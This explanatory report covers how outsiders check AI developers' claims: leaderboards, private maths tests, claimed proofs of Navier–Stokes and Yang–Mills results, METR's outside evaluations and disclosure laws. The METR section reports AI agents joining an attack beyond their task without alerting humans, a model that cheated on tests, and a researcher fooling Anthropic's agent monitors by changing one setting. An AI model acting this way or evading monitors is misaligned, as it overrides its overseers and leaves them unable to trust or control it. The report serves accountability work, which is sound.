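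Arena's rules as of April 30, 2026, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also address the Llama 4 problem. A company can get a score onto the leaderboard shortly before a model's release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company can still test several private variants, and Arena still sends the results only to that company. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Readers know that a preliminary score may be inflated, but without the private scores they can't calculate by how much, because they don't know how many variants the company tried.

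### The trade-off in private test sets

Arena gets new questions from its users every day, but a fixed test like FrontierMath must be kept secret, because developers might otherwise train their models on the answers, even by accident. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are sound, whether the grading is right or who has seen the answers.

FrontierMath has had problems of this kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch found that its grading software had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and that another problem contained an error. In June, Epoch released a major update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of problems. Some of these errors were probably harmless, but readers of the earlier scores, including both of o3's, had no way to find the faulty questions themselves. Thousands of mathematicians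 could have checked a public set for mistakes, though it would soon have been useless for testing new models.

Epoch publishes 12 sample problems, which show what the test is like but don't help outsiders find errors in the rest. It could publish old problems after replacing them, but under the original contract it would need OpenAI's written permission for the ones OpenAI owns.

Another solution is to write new problems for each round of testing. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes one such test, First Proof. The best model solved 6 of 10 new problems in June 2026. New problems can't have leaked into training data, but they are expensive to write, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. Writing new problems also helps only when someone other than the developer sets the test. When a developer announces that an unreleased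 model has proved a new theorem, outsiders have to check the proof itself.

### Verified runs and disclosed funding

In a verified run, the organization behind a test, instead of the developer, runs the model and reports the score. Epoch had access to GPT-5.4 before its release, ran FrontierMath itself, and found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50 percent of Tiers 1 to 3, twice the score OpenAI had claimed for o3. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch's staff had technical trouble with the usual method and entered the Tier 4 questions by hand on the ChatGPT website, so they were testing the product that customers used. In an intermediate arrangement, reported in Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times and Epoch graded the answers. Epoch could vouch for the grading but not for how OpenAI had run the model.

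Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and access alongside its results. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the disclosure with its chart. In *What is Epoch*, Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI's exclusive access has "diminished confidence" in the results of OpenAI's models. It promises to keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer all AI companies access on equal terms.

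Even a verified run can produce more than one score. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test on which people can solve every task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory during long tasks. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of the second score.

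The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure for comparing models. The higher score is still useful to a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's features. Readers had both scores, and the reason they differed, on the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, whereas the public waited four months for an independent score to compare with the company's claim about o3.

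## Mathematical and scientific results claimed for unreleased models

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluids that mathematicians had failed to answer for roughly 90 years. Four weeks later, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of an error. Epoch AI was able to rerun o3 after its release. Outsiders can't do that with an unreleased model, but they can check a proof line by line. A correct proof doesn't show how much human help or computation went into it, or how many failed attempts came first.

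### Six kinds of support

A company that says its model has proved a theorem can support the claim in several ways.

| Support | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Very little | The result is wrong, minor or already known |
| Published output | An announcement with nothing behind it | The proof contains an error that no one has found yet |
| Grading by experts the company chose | Mistakes that a specialist would quickly notice | The graders were lenient or saw only part of the evidence |
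| Independent grading | Bias in the choice of graders | Everyone missed the same subtle error |
| Machine-checked proof | Gaps in the logic of the checked version | The checked statement differs from the advertised one |
| Replication by outsiders with access to the model | Undisclosed human help or one lucky attempt | The key idea was in the training data |

Companies don't always provide these kinds of support in order. For example, they can release a machine-checked proof but withhold the readable version. Only replication tests what the model can do, while the other kinds concern the result.

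### From contests to open problems

In July 2025 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the test was internal and that three former medalists graded it. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet or other tools. OpenAI also published the full solutions on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, so any mathematician could regrade them.

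Readers can't confirm the test conditions, such as the time limit or the number of attempts, from the solutions alone. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked how much each problem had cost to solve and what data OpenAI had trained the model on, but the company kept those details private. Google DeepMind also claimed a gold-level score that month, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu claimed perfect scores in July 2026.

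First Proof, which uses new problems in each round, made independent grading easier. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI systems a week to try ten problems from their own unpublished work. OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI first claimed six solutions but later withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

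In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the model found arrangements with *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs, where δ is a positive constant.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, the main equation is

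∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure (divided by density), *ν* its viscosity and **f** an outside force such as gravity. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for determining whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company's system found a smooth force that makes a fluid at rest speed up without limit in a finite time, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D of the official problem, either of which would settle it. It doesn't show that a fluid can do this without an outside force.

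OpenAI first announced the result on a call with reporters. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) pointed out at that stage that two rival mathematicians had already published machine-checkable proofs of related results. OpenAI then released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, in a post dated the same day. The agents had found the proof on September 5, and Lean had verified it by September 6, so the public waited about two days after the check, a short delay compared with the earlier cases.

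### What Lean checks

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated definitions, axioms and earlier results. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), people still have to check that the statement in Lean means what the mathematicians intended. Checking the statement can be much quicker than reading the proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions by an early version of Astra to ten open problems, with a file listing the exact Lean statement and axioms for each of twelve main results. According to noze, a reader could check those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that human peer review had not begun.

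Even a flawless check of a proof does not establish the intended result if the problem is stated incorrectly. In January 2026, users of a Lean forum discussed an earlier claim about Navier–Stokes that relied on a formal version of the problem from a public collection. One user thought the formal version was wrong, for example because it described a solution with a finite end time *T*, according to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026). The prize problem asks about all future time, and mathematicians already know that smooth solutions exist for a short time, so a formal statement with this flaw could be far easier to prove than the real one.

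On October 6 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check covers only one, and mathematicians still have to verify the other by reading it.

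Formal proofs have become much faster to produce. *Formalization of Erdős problems* reports that two mathematicians took from January to July 2022 to formalize the solution of one Erdős problem in Lean. GPT-6 Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Companies can therefore be expected to provide a Lean version of a major result, though a long proof may still take weeks.

### The 722 manuscripts

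Later in September, OpenAI said its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but didn't say which ones. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that some mathematicians complained they couldn't check a claim without proofs. On October 6, OpenAI published manuscripts that mathematicians could check.

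OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the company was claiming fewer than 722 separate discoveries. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results had a machine-checked proof and about 216 did not. OpenAI warned that some of the unchecked results could contain errors and promised to record corrections and keep old versions public.

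The first errors were found within a day. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. These seventeen are about 2.4 percent of the collection. The share with errors is probably higher, since specialists can't have read most of the manuscripts closely in so short a time.

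Before the release, OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The panel is independent, although Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI formed it. The panel had urged companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computation, and avoid turning discoveries into marketing. OpenAI published estimates of computation, the number of problems it had tried and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts or the model's name.

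The panel did not endorse the results. It asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models that the scientific community can't use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

### How mathematicians responded

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects reactions from the following weeks. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would have errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's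 work. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the number of files, called the release a show of power instead of scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favorite problems.

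Specialists have made progress in checking some of the results. Two manuscripts from OpenAI's model concern the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. They contain claimed proofs of weaker statements, one that no such zero has a real part above 7/8 and the other that none has a real part above 11/12. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said on October 22 that he believed the 11/12 result was correct, though he and others were still checking it.

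On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted 17 million lines of Lean code, produced with Claude, as a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He published no readable proof, because his attempts to get one had produced more than 250,000 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Lean experts expected to verify the code within hours. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that they have since done so. A machine-checked proof can evidently convince people quickly even when nobody fully understands the argument.

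### The proof that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI was less open about its next prize problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. The first part of the problem is to prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, and the second concerns the masses of its particles.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| September 9 | OpenAI's models produce a written proof of existence |
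| October 16 | OpenAI finishes the Lean version |
| October 26 | OpenAI announces the result without publishing either version |
| About November 10 | Five outside physicists endorse the result and publish the Lean code |
| Late November | The physicists publish the 1,147-page written proof |

The public heard about the proof 47 days after the models produced it and could examine the Lean code about two weeks later. OpenAI said it had waited for the Lean version because the work was long and complex. That reason explains the delay only until October 16. The advisory group on mathematics called for immediate release, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department.

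OpenAI chose the physicists who endorsed the proof. They checked that the Lean statement matched the problem but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* also quotes Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calling the proof a "very important milestone".

A later post on the Columbia blog, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the theorem doesn't answer even the first part of the prize problem. Under the official description, proving a weak form of existence isn't enough unless the proof also establishes further properties, and the post says OpenAI proved only the weak form. The dispute is about whether the theorem matches the announcement, which Lean can't check.

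The physicists defended the secrecy by saying they had a responsibility to check the claim before distributing it. That would be a good reason to delay an announcement, but OpenAI had already made one. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* complains that outsiders could not challenge the company's description of the result while the documents were secret. A cryptographic commitment on October 26 could have shown that the November text was unchanged, but critics still could not have read the text in the meantime.

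### Human help, computation and failed attempts

OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten results it released in August. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If it solved every problem it tried, the total was under $20,000. If it tried 1,000 problems at $2,000 each to get ten solutions, the total was $2 million, or $200,000 per solution. Both cases are consistent with what OpenAI published, but the first would mean the model could solve almost any problem of this kind.

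OpenAI disclosed more about the October release. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, the success rate was about 9 percent. If the failures took as long as the successes, the total computation per family was equivalent to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro (3 × 4,000 ÷ 372).

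Readers don't know which problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish them so that mathematicians can see whether the model is weak in particular fields or at particular kinds of argument. It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some were too specialized for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of, and suggested that the model had proposed them. A success rate on problems the model proposed would be hard to compare with one on problems that people found important.

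Two of the most notable results, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A person also edited the zeta manuscript for readability. The three-hour average is therefore weak evidence of how long these two results took.

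OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work is unusually detailed. About 10,000 agents worked at once, and the first proof came after 88 hours. Staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents from other problems, showed them a solution to a related problem, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The result is evidence of what this whole arrangement could do, and someone who gave the same model the problem once might get nothing.

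The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026) estimated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. The cost of running the internal model is unknown, but OpenAI also estimated several million dollars.

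The mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies rarely disclose failed approaches, which often lead to later discoveries, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. Replication would answer some of these questions, but it requires access to the model. By contrast, Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports, so other users can try similar problems themselves.

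### Credit and undisclosed inputs

OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The company later traced the rumor to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity. The rumor was wrong, but it gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on these problems.

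Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's tools for much of their work. Buckmaster asked the company whether it had trained its model on their sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and argued that the proofs were very different. But it said that, "while unlikely," it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Outsiders can't settle the question by comparing the published proofs, because they don't have access to the training data.

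Both teams also relied on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method for building a singularity (a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite) from an endless series of well-behaved solutions. The original method needed a force that was not smooth, and the AI-assisted teams found ways to make it smooth. How much the teams relied on this method is easier to assess because the earlier work is public.

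A similar dispute arose in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen said in *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Another laboratory could test whether the enzymes work as described, but the test wouldn't show who made the discovery. To determine that, outsiders would need to know what the group had told Claude and whether any of it reached the model behind Anthropic's claim.

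These disputes could make researchers more secretive too. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. Tao fears that mathematicians will have less reason to share unfinished work. *Getting Access*, another post on the Columbia blog, reports secondhand that some physicists at a workshop would not discuss their ideas in front of people connected to the companies.

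### Journals, prizes and headlines

OpenAI published its manuscripts on GitHub without going through a journal first. The company says it is considering sites run by the mathematical community for future releases. According to kwnorton, there was no sign by October 29 that journals had finished reviewing the two zeta manuscripts. OpenAI also said it did not intend to claim the Clay Institute's prize for Navier–Stokes.

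News outlets differed in how certain their headlines sounded. On Navier–Stokes, Quanta Magazine wrote that AI "has solved" the problem, although its article added that the result still had to survive further scrutiny. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* was more cautious, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), a *New York Times* story, attributed the claim to the company. Quanta called the Riemann result a "claimed proof" until outsiders had checked the code. Mint's headline on Yang–Mills said that AI had proved the theory "trustworthy", but the article explained that the new proof covered only half of the problem and that the readable version was still secret.

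## METR and other outside evaluators: who decides what is published

An outside evaluator can see things that readers of a system card can't, but the contract that gives it access usually also gives the developer some control over what it publishes. OpenAI approved METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. It could also remove almost any nonpublic information from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an August report on the Hugging Face attack. Both reports still contained findings that were awkward for the company.

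### What the contracts say

An outside evaluator of an unreleased model normally signs a nondisclosure agreement, because it may see the model's private reasoning or training details that competitors would want. An evaluator can also be a weak point in a company's security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. The damage was limited because the key worked only for public models and an attempt to reach internal data failed.

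Outside evaluators have their own secrecy rules, so a missing report may be the evaluator's choice. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover its funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as models. Apollo Research treats every new project as secret until someone makes the case for lowering the secrecy level, and by default its director decides. Apollo says it tries to publish everything it considers safe.

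METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI in six days on the Hugging Face investigation. METR can't pay salaries with credits, but it could not have done the work without them. It mainly needs access from companies, and they can decline to offer it next time.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the clearest description of company review. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But it warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR repeated this warning almost word for word in June 2026, which suggests the terms had hardly changed.

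For the earlier report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report sent to OpenAI. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. The checklist is the most important of these because it contained OpenAI's answers to METR's questions. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that those answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR summarized similar answers, including that OpenAI had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and said it had assumed they were true without verifying them. Readers of the GPT-5 report therefore relied partly on assurances whose exact wording they could not see.

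METR negotiated different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and could then approve which nonpublic evidence METR used, according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the companies had no right to approve the public report.

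| METR's report | What the company could do | What METR left out or changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Review it before publication | Checklist details, reasoning extracts, context on an interim report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Approve it, and block conclusions based on nonpublic information | Nothing that affected conclusions or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report (May 2026) | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | Nothing |
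| *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) | Approve the use of its nonpublic evidence | Some supporting context, without marking each omission |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Approve it, and block conclusions based on nonpublic information | Nothing that affected conclusions or tone |
| Hugging Face (August 2026) | Redact any nonpublic information except the scope and terms of the work | Some reasoning extracts, numbers and technical details |

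### A review that Anthropic could have vetoed

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but calls the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered everything from 0 to 50 percent. Five employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered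 the question.

METR accepted that the risk was low partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. Anthropic did not have that evidence in February.

METR began the review on March 6 and published it 63 days later, on May 8. Anthropic held a general veto because, METR said, the process was still a pilot. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact. METR wrote one version of the review about the risk report as it stood and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second version leaves the complaint about the misreported survey out of its main findings but explains the error in an appendix.

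Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders would have known a review was missing and could have asked why. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR first placed an evaluator inside an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks testing the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. In one case, changing a single setting mislabeled an agent's activity, so the monitors skipped it. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a tester who could only send the model questions would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another bug,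 which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of learning about it.

The result is less alarming than it sounds. METR noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Current models do their hardest reasoning in text that a monitor can read, so it would be much harder for them to avoid being caught.

The investigation at OpenAI was a harder test of independence, because it concerned an incident that had already embarrassed the company. On July 29, nine days after linking its agents to the attack, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate. They were to spend two days in its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days.

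The extra time gave the investigators many more transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI first provided about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. By the last visit, the investigators had about 1,300, covering nearly all the agents that had used a shared message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, but METR searched the transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a human.

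The Decoder reports that, just before the agreement, METR had described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require. The access METR got at OpenAI fell short of that in several ways.

| What METR said investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that was mainly responsible |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
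| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | None, since the training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreed scope also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. METR could therefore explain what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

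Because there was so much data, METR also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes and often described an agent's conduct too charitably, and METR could not rule out that they had lied.

For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Such a statement is useful, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of what is important.

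### Four ways to disclose a review

METR's two placements were *embedded assessments*, in which evaluators get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as the developer's employees. Charnock and colleagues describe four ways to report the results.

| What the public gets | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Least risk to trade secrets and reputation, so developers may be more willing to take part | Nobody outside can judge the review or press the developer to act on it |
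| A statement that a review took place | The review does not happen entirely out of sight | People may take participation as proof of good practice |
| A summary report | Findings and recommendations, possibly with less work to prepare and clear | Readers can't assess the evidence, and the two sides may argue over what to include |
| A detailed report | Readers can assess the evidence, and other developers can learn from it | More work, more disputes over redactions and a greater risk of exposing secrets |

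Either kind of report could include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of everything except the review's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but if the findings were bad enough for the company to block them, the public would learn little more than that a review had taken place.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would have the final say over the text and would state whether the redactions affect its conclusions. They also want both sides to agree on access in advance, so that a developer can't restrict it after an unwelcome finding. If a company can choose when reviews happen, it may invite evaluators mostly when it expects good news.

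Developers also have a legal reason for caution. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could similarly order a developer to hand over an evaluator's private findings. A company that volunteers for scrutiny could therefore create evidence against itself, a risk that a rival avoids by refusing.

### The promises of September 2026

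Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would get desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

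Amodei also proposed that the developer could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. The exception for commercially sensitive material weakens this rule, because an unfavorable finding can drive away customers and so could count as commercially sensitive. The evaluator's right to say that a redaction matters would offer some protection.

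METR's two placements came before these promises, so they don't count toward keeping them. To tell how far either company has kept its promise, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, when their access began and what they may publish. Employee-like access alone is not enough, because employees normally can't publish what they see.

### How to certify a secret test

Sometimes the developer won't hand over its model and the evaluator won't hand over its questions. A *secure enclave* could help. This is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Larkfield, the invented developer, could use one as follows:

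1. Larkfield and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions, grade the answers and output only the score. Both inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip computes a hash of the program, the kind of short code described earlier for cryptographic commitments, and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash, which show that the agreed program is running in a genuine enclave. Larkfield then sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
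4. The program runs the test and issues a signed certificate with the score, a hash of the model and a hash of the questions.

Anyone can check the signature. If Larkfield later gives an inspector the model file, a matching hash will show that it is the one the evaluator tested.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its hardware, and the program must not leak secrets through its output. The certificate doesn't show that the questions were good or that the program got the model's best performance. It also identifies only the file tested, so Larkfield could submit one version of the model and let its staff use another.

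A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids the need to trust the chip. It is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. Charnock and colleagues wrote in their earlier paper on access for evaluators that both tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before companies can use them reliably at scale. Enclaves, for example, still required all parties to be online at the same time.

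Certification doesn't settle who decides what is published, because Larkfield could run the test ten times and show only the best certificate. The two sides could prevent this by having the program send every score to a public log, along with the number of attempts. Larkfield would have to agree to this before it knew the results.

### Do evaluators soften their reports to keep access?

Like the UK AI Security Institute, METR has a reason not to upset the companies that give it models. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that knowing its investigation might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR stands by its conclusions, and the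 changes may have made the report fairer, but readers can't compare the drafts.

METR's publications count against the broader suspicion that it hides bad news. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested the same way, called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and disclosed that it had fooled Anthropic's monitors. The companies didn't cut off METR's access afterward. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack about a month after the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

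However, these findings did not threaten a product. METR's overall verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6 were still reassuring. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would hurt its developer far more. If that finding depended on nonpublic information, OpenAI could have blocked its publication under the June terms. The published reports also don't show how many others companies blocked or evaluators abandoned. Evaluators could reveal such cases by announcing each review when it begins, as Anthropic allowed METR to do, and later listing those that never led to a report.

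## Disclosure laws in California, the European Union, New York and Illinois

Since January 1, 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the day they release a new model to customers. The voluntary commitments that Google and others signed had no such deadline. The European Union requires a much fuller report, but companies send it to a regulator rather than publish it. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Under all four laws, a company that finds a dangerous capability months before release can usually keep it from the public until release.

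### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law places heavier duties on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the threshold depends on computation, a company can't exempt a large model by calling it "not a frontier model", the description OpenAI gave GPT-4.1. But developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law applies to a particular model.

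A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the reporting requirement.

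Under California's law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, even if only a few partners get access. Anthropic never released Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but the law probably still required a report when the Project Glasswing partners got access. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count, so giving METR a model to evaluate doesn't require a report. Google probably couldn't have used this exception for its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because that release went to all its free users.

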